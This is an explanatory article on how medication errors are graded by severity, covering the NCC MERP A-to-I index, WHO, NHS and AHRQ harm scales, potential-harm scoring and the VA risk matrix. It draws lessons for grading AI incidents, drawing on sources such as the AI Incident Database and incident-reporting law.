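# Severity Tiers for AI Failures and the Lessons of Medication Safety

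## What does it mean to grade a failure by severity?

A severity grade is a label for how bad the consequences of a failure were, or could have been. Hospitals have graded medication errors this way for decades. One of the most common scales, from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), has nine categories based on whether the error reached the patient and how much harm followed. Failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also range from trivial to disastrous, and the people who build, test and regulate these systems now need a way to record how severe each failure was.

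### One overdose and its possible outcomes

Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 2 mg of morphine but enters 20 mg. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009), which set out 48 terms for the World Health Organization (WHO), defines an error as a planned action carried out incorrectly or a plan that was wrong from the start. The morphine order is an error of commission, because the doctor did something wrong. Forgetting to prescribe any pain relief would have been an error of omission. "Failure" is a broader term that also covers machines. An infusion pump that runs too fast has failed even if everyone who handled it did their job.

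A hazard exists before anything has gone wrong. An ordering screen that lists 2 mg and 20 mg on adjacent lines is a hazard even on days when nobody picks the wrong line. In a similar example from Runciman and colleagues, staff take a defibrillator to an emergency and find that it is broken, but the patient turns out not to need it.

Once the wrong dose is in the system, its course depends on other people and on luck.

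| What happens | Does the error reach the patient? | Harm | Term in the WHO vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen invites a wrong choice, but nobody has made one | There is no error yet | None | Hazard |
| A pharmacist notices the 20 mg order and corrects it | No | None | Near miss |
| A nurse gives 20 mg to a patient whose body is used to opioids | Yes | None that anyone can detect | No harm incident |
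| A nurse gives 20 mg to a frail patient, who stops breathing and dies | Yes | Death | Harmful incident |

"Incident" covers everything here except the hazard. It means an event or circumstance that led, or could have led, to unnecessary harm. A surgeon's incision doesn't count, because the injury is necessary for treatment. Harm includes any impairment of the body's structure or function and the ill effects of that impairment, even pain, fear and grief.

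Some people use "near miss" more broadly. *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, a survey of staff at a Ugandan referral hospital, applies it to a serious error that does no damage "because of chance or because it is intercepted". By that definition, the harmless 20 mg dose is also a near miss. The broader sense is easier to apply outside hospitals, as long as reach (whether the failure got to someone it could hurt) is recorded separately. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* points out that the WHO scheme has no way to separate an incident that never carried any risk from one that a timely intervention stopped.

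### What severity leaves out

The phrase "severity of error" is slightly misleading. Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, note that it refers to the actual or potential harm people associate with an error, not to the error itself. The error the pharmacist caught and the one that killed the patient began with the same wrong entry, so the doctor did nearly the same thing in both cases, even though the actual harm differed enormously. People intercept many errors before they reach a patient, and only a small proportion of errors do any harm.

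Severity is also distinct from probability. Runciman and colleagues reserve the word "risk" for the probability that an incident will occur. A ward might give paracetamol late every night and a fatal dose of morphine once in twenty years. The morphine death gets the higher grade, but a manager deciding where to spend money also needs to know how often each error happens, which can't be read from the grade of a single event.

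Causes are also recorded separately from severity. The WHO vocabulary lists them as contributing factors, such as a badly planned rota, and sorts incidents by type. If someone sets up an infusion pump wrongly and the patient gets too much sedative and stops breathing, the incident counts under both "medication" and "equipment", but neither label affects how severe it is.

Blame is harder to separate from severity, because people who learn of a terrible outcome look for someone to blame. Yet a nurse who skips a required double check may harm nobody, while a careful colleague may make one slip that kills a patient. The skipped check is what Runciman and colleagues call a violation, a deliberate departure from a rule that is rarely malicious and sometimes routine. A grade based on outcome would rate the careful nurse's slip as far more severe than the violation.

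Another problem is that severe harm is not always preventable. A patient with no known allergy may die of a reaction to the right drug at the right dose. Death is the most severe harm, but no error occurred. Had the allergy been in the chart, the same death would have been preventable. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* notes that errors need not cause injury and that treatment can injure patients without any error. WHO's own documents define the terms differently. Runciman and colleagues use "adverse event" for any incident that results in harm, whereas WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) limits it to preventable harm and classes the rest as "adverse reaction". The definition in NCC MERP's *Two Decades* counts only preventable events as medication errors.

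### Order without distance

Severity tiers are ordinal, meaning they rank outcomes from better to worse without measuring how much worse one is than another. They rank death as worse than a rash, for example, but don't show whether it is ten times worse or ten thousand times worse.

Adding up severity grades requires giving each tier a number, and the choice of numbers can change which total is worse. Suppose two wards each record ten medication errors on a scale with the tiers no harm, minor harm, severe harm and death. Ward A has nine errors without harm and one death, while ward B has ten errors with minor harm. If the tiers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, ward A totals 3 and ward B totals 10, so B looks worse. If they score 0, 1, 10 and 100, ward A totals 100 and ward B still totals 10, so A looks worse. Both sets of scores keep the tiers in order. Choosing between them requires a judgement about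 how many minor injuries are as bad as one death, which more careful grading can't settle.

Some comparisons do survive without such a judgement. Write *w*₀ ≤ *w*₁ ≤ *w*₂ ≤ *w*₃ for the weights of the four tiers, and *N*ₖ for the number of errors in tier *k* or worse. The weighted total is then

*w*₀*N*₀ + (*w*₁ − *w*₀)*N*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)*N*₂ + (*w*₃ − *w*₂)*N*₃.

None of the differences in brackets can be negative. So if two wards have the same number of errors, and one has at least as many as the other at every cut-off, its total is at least as high whatever the weights. Wards A and B don't meet this condition, because B has more errors at "minor harm or worse" (ten against one) and A has more deaths (one against none). In such a case, the honest way to report the errors is to give the count in each tier.

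A numerical scale is meant to show how far apart the levels of harm are. Assunção-Costa and colleagues asked a physician, a nurse and two pharmacists to score the potential harm of medication errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death). They averaged the four scores and classed errors under 3 as minor, 3 to 7 as moderate and above 7 as severe. Averaging makes sense only if the step from 2 to 3 is about as large as the step from 8 to 9, which is a strong assumption when the last step ends in death. Sorting the averages into tiers also discards much of the detail in the scores. Of the 203 errors, 82.8% were classed as moderate, a tier that covers both a 3.1 and a 6.9. The highest average was only 7.7, so the gap between a severe error and a moderate one could be much smaller than the gap between two moderate ones.

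Even the order of the tiers can be doubtful. Runciman and colleagues observe that earlier scales tended to merge the nature, severity and duration of harm into one ranking. Whoever defines the tiers has to decide whether a week of intense pain is worse than slight permanent numbness, which is a question about values.

### What the grade is for

The simplest use of a grade is to count failures and compare the counts. NCC MERP (2022) describes its index as a way to track medication errors consistently. This requires the categories to mean the same thing in every hospital and every year, though it hardly matters whether the steps between them are even. The counts also depend heavily on who reports. WHO cites studies in which reporting systems picked up 7–15% of adverse events, so if a hospital's staff start to report more freely, its figures can show more harm even though its care hasn't changed.

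A second use of severity grades is choosing which failures to learn from. One large hospital in the English Midlands receives 30,000 reports a year, and a team that cannot investigate them all has to select some. If it selects by harm done, it will pick the morphine death but pass over the pharmacist's catch, which could have exposed the same faulty screen before anyone died. WHO reproduces a comparison by the safety researcher Carl Macrae in which other industries seek out reports that are serious, specific or surprising, while health care tends to encourage reports of everything and chart the totals. Severity tiers do not show whether a failure was surprising, so an organisation that wants to learn may need to record that separately.

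People can also use severity grades to score a hospital, a drug-dispensing robot or an AI model. An ordinal scale isn't enough for this, because a score requires a weight for each tier and the scale only ranks them.

Finally, a grade can trigger action. Some reporting systems require staff to report deaths, severe harm and "never events" (shocking mistakes such as surgery on the wrong part of the body) but let them decide whether to report lesser incidents. This kind of trigger needs one clear line that a tired person can apply on the day, before all the facts are known. Finer distinctions on either side of the line add little. But when crossing the line can lead to an investigation, anyone who would be burdened by one has a reason to grade the case just below it. WHO warns that using a reporting system mainly for accountability can make staff afraid to report at all. Wei and Heim (2025),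 in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that systems meant for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For instance, few people will voluntarily report their own mistakes to a regulator that can fine them for those mistakes.

### From hospital reports to AI incidents

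Hospitals adopted reporting systems partly in imitation of aviation and other dangerous industries, which had long collected and investigated their accidents and had generally done better than health care at reducing risk. Around 2000, two major reports, *To Err Is Human* in the United States and *An Organisation with a Memory* in the United Kingdom, drew attention to how much harm hospitals were doing, and learning from what went wrong seemed like common sense. NCC MERP is slightly older. According to Pharmacy Times (2025), a coalition of public and private bodies founded it in 1995, after inconsistent definitions and severity grades had long made it hard to compare error rates between institutions. NCC MERP says that by 1996 it had recognised the need for a standard set of categories. Results since then have been mixed. According to WHO, the early optimism has given way to scepticism that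 reporting by itself makes care safer.

AI has reached a similar point, with many reports and little agreement on how to sort them. The fullest hand-edited record is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of "harms or near harms" from deployed AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives its annual totals as fewer than 100 incidents until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The pace has since increased. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counted 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026, and a later instalment counted 148 for May to July, which took the numbering to 1618. By mid-November 2026 the database's front page showed Incident 1828, at least 210 entries later.

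These figures count recorded incidents and don't measure harm directly. Editors assign an incident its number when they process it, sometimes years after the event, and Atherton traces one cluster of entries from Kosovo to a deliberate search through older local news. Atherton also told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer press attention, and that the reported cases are a fraction of what people experience. An automated monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in October 2026, yet incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. Recorded incidents have increased, but it is unclear how much of the increase reflects more harm.

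A bare count also hides how severe each incident was. In Atherton's list for May to July, Incidents 1503 and 1492 are one entry each. In Incident 1503, a name-reading system reportedly skipped some graduates and misannounced others at an Arizona college ceremony. Incident 1492 is a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated.

The definitions are unsettled too. Wei and Heim use stages close to the hospital ones, running from hazard to near miss to harm event, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include harm that never materialised. They also ask how to count a failure that one model repeats across many people or deployments. In the morphine case, a doctor who enters 20 instead of 2 endangers one patient, while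 a prescribing model with the same fault could endanger patients in every hospital that uses it. It is not obvious whether to count that as one very severe incident or thousands of ordinary ones.

Tests of AI models, like the incident lists, don't grade failures by severity. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. According to Stanford HAI, it rewards correct answers, penalizes incorrect ones, and gives no penalty for declining to answer. The scoring as described doesn't account for what would happen if someone acted on a wrong answer, so a tenfold error in a morphine dose would count the same as a slip about a programming library. Lawmakers have had less freedom to ignore severity. The EU's AI Act attaches reporting duties to "serious" incidents and California's SB 53 to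 "critical" ones, so a company has to decide within days whether its own failure qualifies.

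## How does the medication error index sort errors by reach and harm?

Hospital staff make a similar decision when they report a medication error, and many use the NCC MERP index to do so. The index has nine categories, A to I.

### From a hospital form to a national scale

Some hospitals graded medication errors before NCC MERP existed. On its page for the index, NCC MERP cites a scheme that Hartwig, Denger and Schneider (1991) described in *Severity-indexed, incident report-based medication error-reporting program*. Staff at a large teaching hospital in Ohio filed ordinary incident reports, then filled in a second form with the type of error, the point where the system broke down and the class of drug. Each error also had a severity rank based on the patient's outcome. The hospital kept this information in a database, so it could see which drugs and steps were involved in its worst errors.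 It received between 73 and 141 reports a month in 1990, and the number increased during the year. Hartwig and colleagues acknowledged that the reports understated the number of errors but found them good enough to show where the problems were.

NCC MERP's index dates from 1996 and was at first a list in descending order. The Council approved a new version in June 2001, along with a flowchart for choosing a category, according to NCC MERP's *Meeting Summary* (2001). Gallagher and Nadzam (2015) explain in *Two Decades of Coordinating Medication Safety Efforts* that the nine categories stayed the same, but the Council clarified their definitions. It added pain to the definition of harm when hospitals were starting to check pain routinely as a "fifth" vital sign. It also added wording about treatment to keep a patient alive and extended the harm categories to errors that "may have contributed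 to" harm.

The Council also redrew the list as a circle with nine equal slices. Equal slices suit an ordinal scale, but a circle has no top or bottom, and this one puts death next to "no error". The colours were also confusing until 2022, with green for death and red for "no error". The Council then switched to yellow, gold, orange and red to match the severity of the outcome.

### The nine categories

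The current index, which NCC MERP (2022) divides into four groups, runs as follows in paraphrase.

| Group | Category | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No error | A | Something could cause an error, but no error has occurred |
| Error, no harm | B | The error did not reach the patient |
| Error, no harm | C | The error reached the patient but did no harm |
| Error, no harm | D | The error reached the patient, and staff had to monitor the patient to confirm there was no harm, or step in to prevent it |
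| Error, harm | E | The error caused, or may have contributed to, temporary harm that required intervention |
| Error, harm | F | The error caused, or may have contributed to, temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| Error, harm | G | The error caused, or may have contributed to, permanent harm |
| Error, harm | H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| Error, death | I | The error caused, or may have contributed to, the patient's death |

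Category A is a hazard, and category B is a near miss. Categories C and D are near misses only in the broader sense of the term.

### Grading an insulin overdose

NCC MERP (2001) set out nine yes-or-no questions in a flowchart to help people choose a category. Suppose a patient is due 5 units of insulin and a nurse draws up 50. Overdoses like this happen. Insulin was the most common high-alert drug (one with a higher risk of serious harm if misused) among the serious medication errors that Pennsylvania facilities reported in 2025. Ro (2026), in *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025*, also cites earlier work linking large insulin overdoses to syringe mistakes.

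The grader first asks whether an error occurred. If a ward keeps ordinary syringes in the same drawer as insulin syringes, but nobody has picked up the wrong one, no error has occurred and the grade is A.

If there was an error, the next question is whether it reached the patient. If the nurse draws up 50 units of insulin and a colleague notices while checking the dose, the error is category B and none of the remaining questions applies. A tenfold overdose caught this way therefore gets the same grade as a spelling mistake that a pharmacist corrects.

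Once the patient has had the injection, the grader first asks whether the patient died, then asks about lesser harm. If nobody notices the overdose and the patient dies of low blood sugar during the night, the grade is I.

If the patient survives, the grader asks whether the error did any harm. An error that did no harm is category D if staff had to monitor the patient more closely or step in to prevent harm. For example, the nurse might realise the mistake within minutes, give glucose, check the patient's blood sugar every hour and find that it never falls too low. Category C is for errors that needed no such response, such as a second vitamin tablet given by mistake.

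The four remaining questions apply to patients who were harmed but survived. They cover whether the patient needed life-sustaining treatment, whether the harm was temporary, whether it was permanent, and whether it led to or prolonged a hospital stay. Suppose the patient's blood sugar does fall, leaving them shaky and confused. They recover within the hour, but the doctors keep them in hospital for two extra nights, so the error is category F. Without the extra nights it would be E. Lasting brain damage would make it G, and needing a ventilator would make it H.

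As with the morphine order, the same mistake can receive almost any grade, depending on how soon somebody notices it and how the patient's body responds.

An error's category can change because the outcome may not be clear when somebody files the report. At Al-Noor Specialist Hospital in Mecca, the person who finds the error chooses a preliminary category. A medication safety officer then investigates, changes the category if necessary and tells the reporter (Wali, Alqurashi and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting clinically significant medication errors*). *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) used 27 scenarios to test whether different people would choose the same category.

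### Omissions, causes and kinds of harm

The Council specifies in a footnote to the index that an error of omission does reach the patient. When a nurse forgets a dose of a blood thinner, the patient goes without it, and there is no wrong drug to intercept. Latif, Rawat and colleagues (2013), in *National study on the distribution, causes, and consequences of voluntarily reported medication errors*, analysed 839,553 errors from 537 hospitals in MEDMARX, an anonymous US reporting system. Omission was the most common type, at 26% of errors in intensive care and 28% elsewhere, and under the footnote none of those omissions can be category B.

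The rule is awkward when somebody notices an omission early. Suppose a doctor forgets to order a blood thinner, and a pharmacist spots the gap an hour before the first dose is due. Category B seems right because the patient hasn't missed a dose, but a literal reading of the footnote rules it out.

An error is category I if it "may have contributed to" a death, so graders don't have to prove what caused the death, which often can't be determined from a patient's chart. If a frail patient with pneumonia misses a dose of antibiotic and dies two days later, the error is category I because the missed dose may have made a difference, even though nobody can show that it did. Category I will therefore include some people who would have died anyway, so its total is not a count of people killed by medication errors.

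The flowchart is stricter because the grader must decide whether the error *did* contribute to or result in death. A grader who relies on it alone might answer no for the pneumonia patient, answer no again when asked about harm, and end up at C or D. Graders could therefore place the same death near the bottom of the scale or at the top, depending on which of the Council's two tools they used.

Category H has a different inconsistency. Gallagher and Nadzam describe the 2001 change as covering all the harmful categories, E through I. But the current definition of H covers an error that "required" life-sustaining intervention and omits "may have contributed to". Read strictly, the definitions require a firmer causal link for a patient who was resuscitated than for one who died.

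The index defines harm broadly, including impaired emotional or psychological function as well as physical injury and pain. A patient who learns that they received somebody else's chemotherapy might be physically unhurt but unable to sleep for a week. If they need treatment for the anxiety, the error is category E. The definition covers only the patient, so the distress of a relative or of the nurse who made the mistake doesn't affect the grade.

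### Grading by the care a patient received

Several categories depend on what staff did for the patient as well as on the injury. This is practical because a chart usually shows whether somebody was admitted, treated or put on a ventilator, but may contain little about how much they suffered. However, it also means that the quality of care can change the grade.

The same error can receive different grades depending on how the hospital responds. Suppose two wards give the same insulin overdose to similar patients, and neither patient is harmed. A ward that checks the patient's blood sugar every hour records a D, which is a worse grade than the C recorded by a ward that doesn't realise it should check and discovers the error a week later. Fast treatment can instead improve the grade, because glucose given after ten minutes might keep a case at E that would otherwise have reached H. The number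 of free beds can also affect the grade, since a hospital with space may keep a recovering patient overnight (F), while a full one sends a similar patient home (E).

The Council also defines "intervention" loosely. It may include a change in therapy, so merely cancelling the next dose could count. Life-sustaining intervention "includes" support for the heart and breathing, such as CPR, defibrillation and intubation. A patient whose kidneys fail after an overdose may need dialysis to survive, but the definition neither lists dialysis nor rules it out.

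No category fits temporary harm that passes without treatment, such as an evening of nausea after a wrong dose. Categories B to D are for errors without harm, while E is for temporary harm that required intervention. The flowchart leads to E because it has no question about whether temporary harm needed treatment. A grader using only the written definitions might reasonably choose C instead, which would move the case out of the harm group.

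### Is H really worse than G?

The order of the harm categories is debatable too. An overdose of some antibiotics can cause permanent deafness, which would be category G. If a different error stops a patient's heart, and the patient is defibrillated and goes home healthy two days later, the error gets the higher grade of H. Most people would probably prefer the cardiac arrest to a lifetime of deafness. The official order makes more sense as a measure of how close a patient came to dying than as a measure of what the patient lost.

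Categories F and G raise a similar problem. An overdose of a blood thinner might cause internal bleeding and three weeks in hospital, followed by a full recovery. A leaking drip might leave a small permanent scar. The scar gets the higher grade, G, because it is permanent, even though the bleeding was far more dangerous and unpleasant.

The categories also overlap. A patient who needs a ventilator and is left with brain damage fits both G and H. The category assigned depends on whether the grader considers permanent harm or life support first, and either choice leaves out something important. A hospital could avoid ranking these two facts by recording them separately, along with the length of the stay.

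### What the index leaves out

The index does not record the cause of an error. The Council left it out deliberately because it had a separate tool for that, the Taxonomy of Medication Errors, released in 1999. Patient outcome is only one of the taxonomy's eight major categories. Others cover the product, the personnel involved, the type of error, its causes and the factors that contributed to it. Hospitals that adopt only the A-to-I scale can therefore count their serious errors without learning why they happened.

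The index also leaves out probability, as does any grade given to a single event. Dividing the number of reports by the number of doses or patients doesn't solve this. At the June 2001 meeting, Council members stressed that an "error rate" calculated from reports is an error-reporting rate. In 2002 the Council stated that such rates have no value for comparing healthcare organisations, which differ in their patients, culture, definitions and methods of detecting errors.

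The index also doesn't account for the number of people affected. Its definitions all refer to "the patient". If a pharmacy mislabels a batch of syringes and twelve patients get the wrong dose, the definitions don't specify whether that is one error or twelve, or which grade to use if the patients have different outcomes.

### How reports are distributed

In hospitals where pharmacists do most of the reporting, very few reported errors reached a patient. *Exploring Medication Errors with Antipsychotics in Saudi Arabia* (Alshehri, Al Awn and colleagues, 2025) analyses 35,077 reports from hospitals affiliated with the Saudi Ministry of Health, where reporting is mandatory. *Patterns of medication errors across therapeutic drug classes* (Wali, Alqurashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown for all types of drug at Al-Noor, where reporting is voluntary.

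| Category | Antipsychotics, Ministry of Health hospitals | All drugs, Al-Noor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14,891 (42.5%) | 188 (2.9%) |
| B | 19,794 (56.4%) | 6,023 (93.5%) |
| C | 326 (0.9%) | 204 (3.2%) |
| D | 26 (0.1%) | 24 (0.4%) |
| E and F | 13 (0.04%) | 2 (0.03%) |
| G | 0 | 1 (0.02%) |
| H and I | 0 | 0 |
| No category recorded | 27 (0.1%) | 104 (left out of the percentages) |

The shares in category A may differ so much partly because the line between A and B is hard to draw. The most common problem in the antipsychotic reports, at 40.5%, was missing prescription information, such as the patient's age, allergies or diagnosis. One grader could call that an error that the pharmacist caught (B), while another could call it a circumstance that might lead to an error (A). In a third Saudi dataset, of 23,355 reports from psychiatric hospitals, 31.5% were in A and 56.3% in B (Alenzi, Alsheikh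 and colleagues, 2024, *Medication Errors in Psychiatric Hospitals*).

American reports have a very different distribution. MEDMARX received 235,159 records in 2003. According to Drug Topics' *Medication error trends for 1999-2003* (2005), 45% of the errors reached the patient, 1.51% did some harm and 24 were fatal. Much of the gap is probably due to who reports errors and at what stage. Pharmacists and their assistants filed 88% of the Saudi antipsychotic reports, and they generally see a prescription in time to correct it. Only 0.8% of those errors happened when someone was giving the patient the drug. In MEDMARX, Latif and colleagues found that 44% of errors in intensive care and 33% elsewhere happened at that stage, when few people are left to catch them.

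A better comparison uses only errors that reached a patient. Harmful errors made up 0.04% of the antipsychotic reports and 1.51% of the 2003 MEDMARX records, a difference of about fortyfold. But among errors that reached a patient, the harmful share was about 3.6% in the Saudi data and 3.4% in MEDMARX. At Al-Noor it was 1.3%, though from only three harmful errors. Leaving out categories A and B removes most of the effect of how many intercepted errors people report, but not every bias, since staff may still be more likely to report an error that hurt somebody.

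The same effect makes trends hard to interpret. Between 1999 and 2003, the share of MEDMARX errors that staff intercepted rose from 23% to 38%, which Drug Topics called favourable. Hospitals may have become better at catching errors, or may have started reporting more of the ones they caught. More recently, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) found that Pennsylvania's reports of serious events of all kinds rose by 2.4% in a year while high-harm events fell by 5.8%, but cautioned that such changes may come from variation in reporting.

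Results also depend on where researchers draw the line between categories. In their study of drug classes at Al-Noor, Wali and colleagues counted E to G as harmful, which gave three errors, or 0.05%. That was too few for a predictive model, so in their other study of the hospital's reports they counted C to G as "clinically significant". This gave 227 errors, or 3.5%, of which 201 had reached the patient without doing any harm.

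Severity grades can still help a safety team notice risks that a plain count would understate. Ro compared 303 serious medication errors in Pennsylvania with 46,380 less serious reports, which the state calls incidents. High-alert drugs were involved in 47.2% of the serious errors but only 14.6% of the incidents. Latif and colleagues found that errors in intensive care had about 1.9 times the odds of causing harm, and 2.5 times the odds of being linked to a death, compared with errors elsewhere in the hospital.

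The grades are much less informative about errors that staff intercept. At Al-Noor, 6,023 reports are in category B, and the grade doesn't distinguish a missing detail from an overdose that could have killed somebody. The Council was already aware of this problem in June 2001, when it set up a working group to study potential errors at the same meeting where it approved the revised index.

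## Should a grade record the harm done or the harm that could have followed?

A hospital can tell category B reports apart only by grading potential harm, meaning the harm each error could plausibly have done. Safety bodies disagree about whether this is wise.

One reason to grade by actual harm is that it determines what the patient needs. Someone who loses their hearing to an antibiotic overdose needs treatment and an explanation, however unlikely that outcome was. Actual harm is also easier to check. If two reviewers disagree about whether a patient stayed in hospital longer, they can look at the chart, but no chart shows what a drug would have done to a patient who never got it.

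The argument for grading potential harm is that outcomes depend heavily on luck, as with the morphine order. A hospital that acts only on actual harm has to wait until a patient is hurt, and it has fewer cases to learn from. *Patterns of Safety Incidents in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* covers 94 medication errors, of which five harmed a patient and another 37 could have.

### Scales of actual harm

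WHO, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) and England's National Health Service (NHS) all have scales for actual harm. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) grades harm mainly by symptoms and treatment. The AHRQ Harm Scale and the Oregon Patient Safety Commission's similarly worded *What was the extent of harm to the patient?* grade it by how far the injury affects the patient's life. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* adds time limits.

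| Level | WHO | AHRQ | NHS (physical harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms, no treatment | No harm | No physical harm |
| Mild or low | Mild symptoms or brief loss of function, with little or no treatment | Minimal symptoms, or only extra treatment, monitoring or time in hospital | Extra observation or minor treatment, and at most one further visit |
| Moderate | Further treatment, a longer stay, or lasting harm | An injury that affects function or quality of life, but not severely | Under two weeks' extra hospital care and under six months' further treatment |
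| Severe | Life-saving or major treatment, a shorter life, or major lasting harm | An injury that significantly interferes with function or quality of life | Permanent harm, immediate life-saving treatment, a shorter life, or care beyond the moderate limits |
| Death | The incident probably caused or hastened the death | Death | The incident may have contributed to the death |

These scales can give the same case different grades. Suppose a drug error stops someone's heart, and they go home healthy after defibrillation. WHO and the NHS would call that severe because staff had to save the patient's life. On the AHRQ scale it could be mild, because the grader considers how much impairment will remain after treatment.

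Grading actual harm still involves some prediction. An NHS reporter may have to decide on the first day whether a patient "is likely to need" six months of treatment. But the forecast is about a real patient, and staff can correct the grade later.

NHS England tells staff not to speculate about more severe harm that didn't occur. It wants grades consistent enough to compare, and other duties depend on them, including the duty to be open with patients. If a pharmacist intercepts a drug meant for a patient, the grade is "no harm", and the reporter explains in free text how the patient was protected. For a hazard that involved no patient, such as a fault in a medicine store, the reporter instead answers a question about whether there is an imminent risk of severe harm or death within two weeks. NHS England accepts that the answers are "subjective and speculative" but uses them to decide which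 risks to review nationally. The guidance describes this question only for incidents without patients, so reporters may be asked to judge the potential harm from a faulty fridge but not from an intercepted overdose.

The NHS grades also put most reports in the bottom two levels. NHS England found that 94.2% of the 739,846 incidents with a recorded degree of harm in January to March 2026 involved low or no physical harm. The grade gives a safety team little help in choosing among those roughly 697,000 reports.

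### Scoring harm that didn't happen

*A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors* (Dean and Barber, 1999) presents the 0-to-10 scale that the Brazilian hospital study used. Judges can use it to grade errors without knowing the outcome. Thirty health professionals from four UK hospitals tried it on 50 errors. Sixteen of the errors were published cases with known outcomes, and Dean and Barber used those outcomes to check the scores.

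They also worked out how many judges a reliable score needs. In a simplified version of their model, the reliability of an average across *n* judges is

*V* / (*V* + *E*/*n*),

where *V* is the variance due to real differences between the errors and *E* is the variance from everything else, such as one judge being harsher than another. Dean and Barber wanted a reliability above 0.8, which took at least four judges. Working backwards through the formula, a single judge would reach only about 0.5 to 0.6, so nearly half of the variation in that judge's scores would be noise. Researchers therefore usually take the mean of four or five experts' scores, and a mean above 7 counts as severe.

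This method can grade errors even when there is no patient to harm. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, filmed 15 teams treating a mannequin. The teams gave 180 doses, and 52 involved an error. A scale of actual harm would have given all 52 errors the same grade, but five experts rated 30 of them minor, 16 moderate and 6 severe. The worst, at 8.8, was a tenfold overdose of the anaesthetic thiopentone. A nurse had read the dose from the line above, which was for another drug, and gave 320 mg instead of 32 mg.

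Potential harm can also be scored for intercepted errors. In the Brazilian study by Assunção-Costa and colleagues, an observer stepped in when staff offered a patient warfarin, a blood thinner, prescribed for someone else. The patient never took it, so the error would be a category B on the NCC MERP index, but the panel scored its potential harm above 7.

Another approach is to rewrite the NCC MERP index. Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, planned a study of drips and infusion pumps in 16 English hospitals. Observers who spotted a dangerous error would alert the nurse, so the outcome would often be a poor guide to how serious the error was. Category F, for instance, originally covered errors that may have contributed to temporary harm and a longer hospital stay, and the researchers changed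 it to cover errors that "would be likely to have caused" these effects. They also split category A into harmless departures from procedure and circumstances that could cause an error.

ECLIPSE also used the Dean and Barber method, and the two sets of grades matched poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.36 across 155 errors. Experts scored 17 errors as moderate, but local staff had put 11 of those in category C, meaning harm was unlikely. The difference may come from the scales or from the people using them, since local staff knew more about the patients than the experts, who had only written descriptions.

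Potential harm is difficult to grade partly because the term has several meanings. Suppose a wrong dose does nothing to 99 patients in 100 and kills the other one. The most likely outcome is no harm, so the ECLIPSE index would put the error in C. The worst plausible outcome is death. Weighting each possible outcome by its probability would give a grade in between. A hospital needs to tell its graders which meaning to use.

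*Validity and reliability of a method to estimate the potential harm of medication errors* (2025) tested the third option. Thirty judges estimated how likely each of 50 errors was to cause each of five levels of harm, and a formula turned their answers into a score from 0 to 10. They also scored the errors by the Dean and Barber method, which asks for a single number. The two sets of scores were almost identical (*R*² = 0.99), so judges who give a single number may already be allowing for how likely the harm is. Both methods needed at least three judges. The extra questions didn't make the scores more reliable, although 59% of the judges preferred them.

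### Combining severity with probability

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses probability more explicitly. Its safety assessment code combines an event's severity with how often it is likely to happen, and the score helps determine whether the hospital must investigate. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) recommends this kind of system and reproduces the VA's matrix.

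| Probability | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times a year) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional (several times in 1 to 2 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon (sometime in 2 to 5 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote (sometime in 5 to 30 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 3 requires a root cause analysis, a formal investigation into why the event happened. In one worked example, a patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, hip and shoulder, but X-rays show no fractures. The actual harm is minor, but similar falls can kill, so the grader chooses "catastrophic" and the score is 3.

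Actual harm can mislead even when a patient dies. Suppose a heart monitor in intensive care fails to sound its alarm. Nurses see the abnormal rhythm anyway, but the patient has an order not to resuscitate, so they correctly let him die. The faulty alarm didn't cause the death, so a grade based on actual harm would not lead to an investigation. With a different patient, or with no nurse in the room, the same fault could have been fatal. The potential grade is therefore catastrophic, and the hospital has to investigate.

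The VA's rules are not entirely consistent. The handbook says to grade actual adverse events by the patient's real condition and close calls by a reasonable worst case, and the Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix* repeats this. But the worked examples tell graders to use whichever of the two is worse. If an overdose makes a patient briefly ill but could have killed them, the handbook's rule might give a 1 and the examples' rule would give a 3. New Zealand avoids the conflict by using actual outcomes throughout. The Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2019–20* (2019) applies this rule to a similarly named code, in which 1 is the most severe score.

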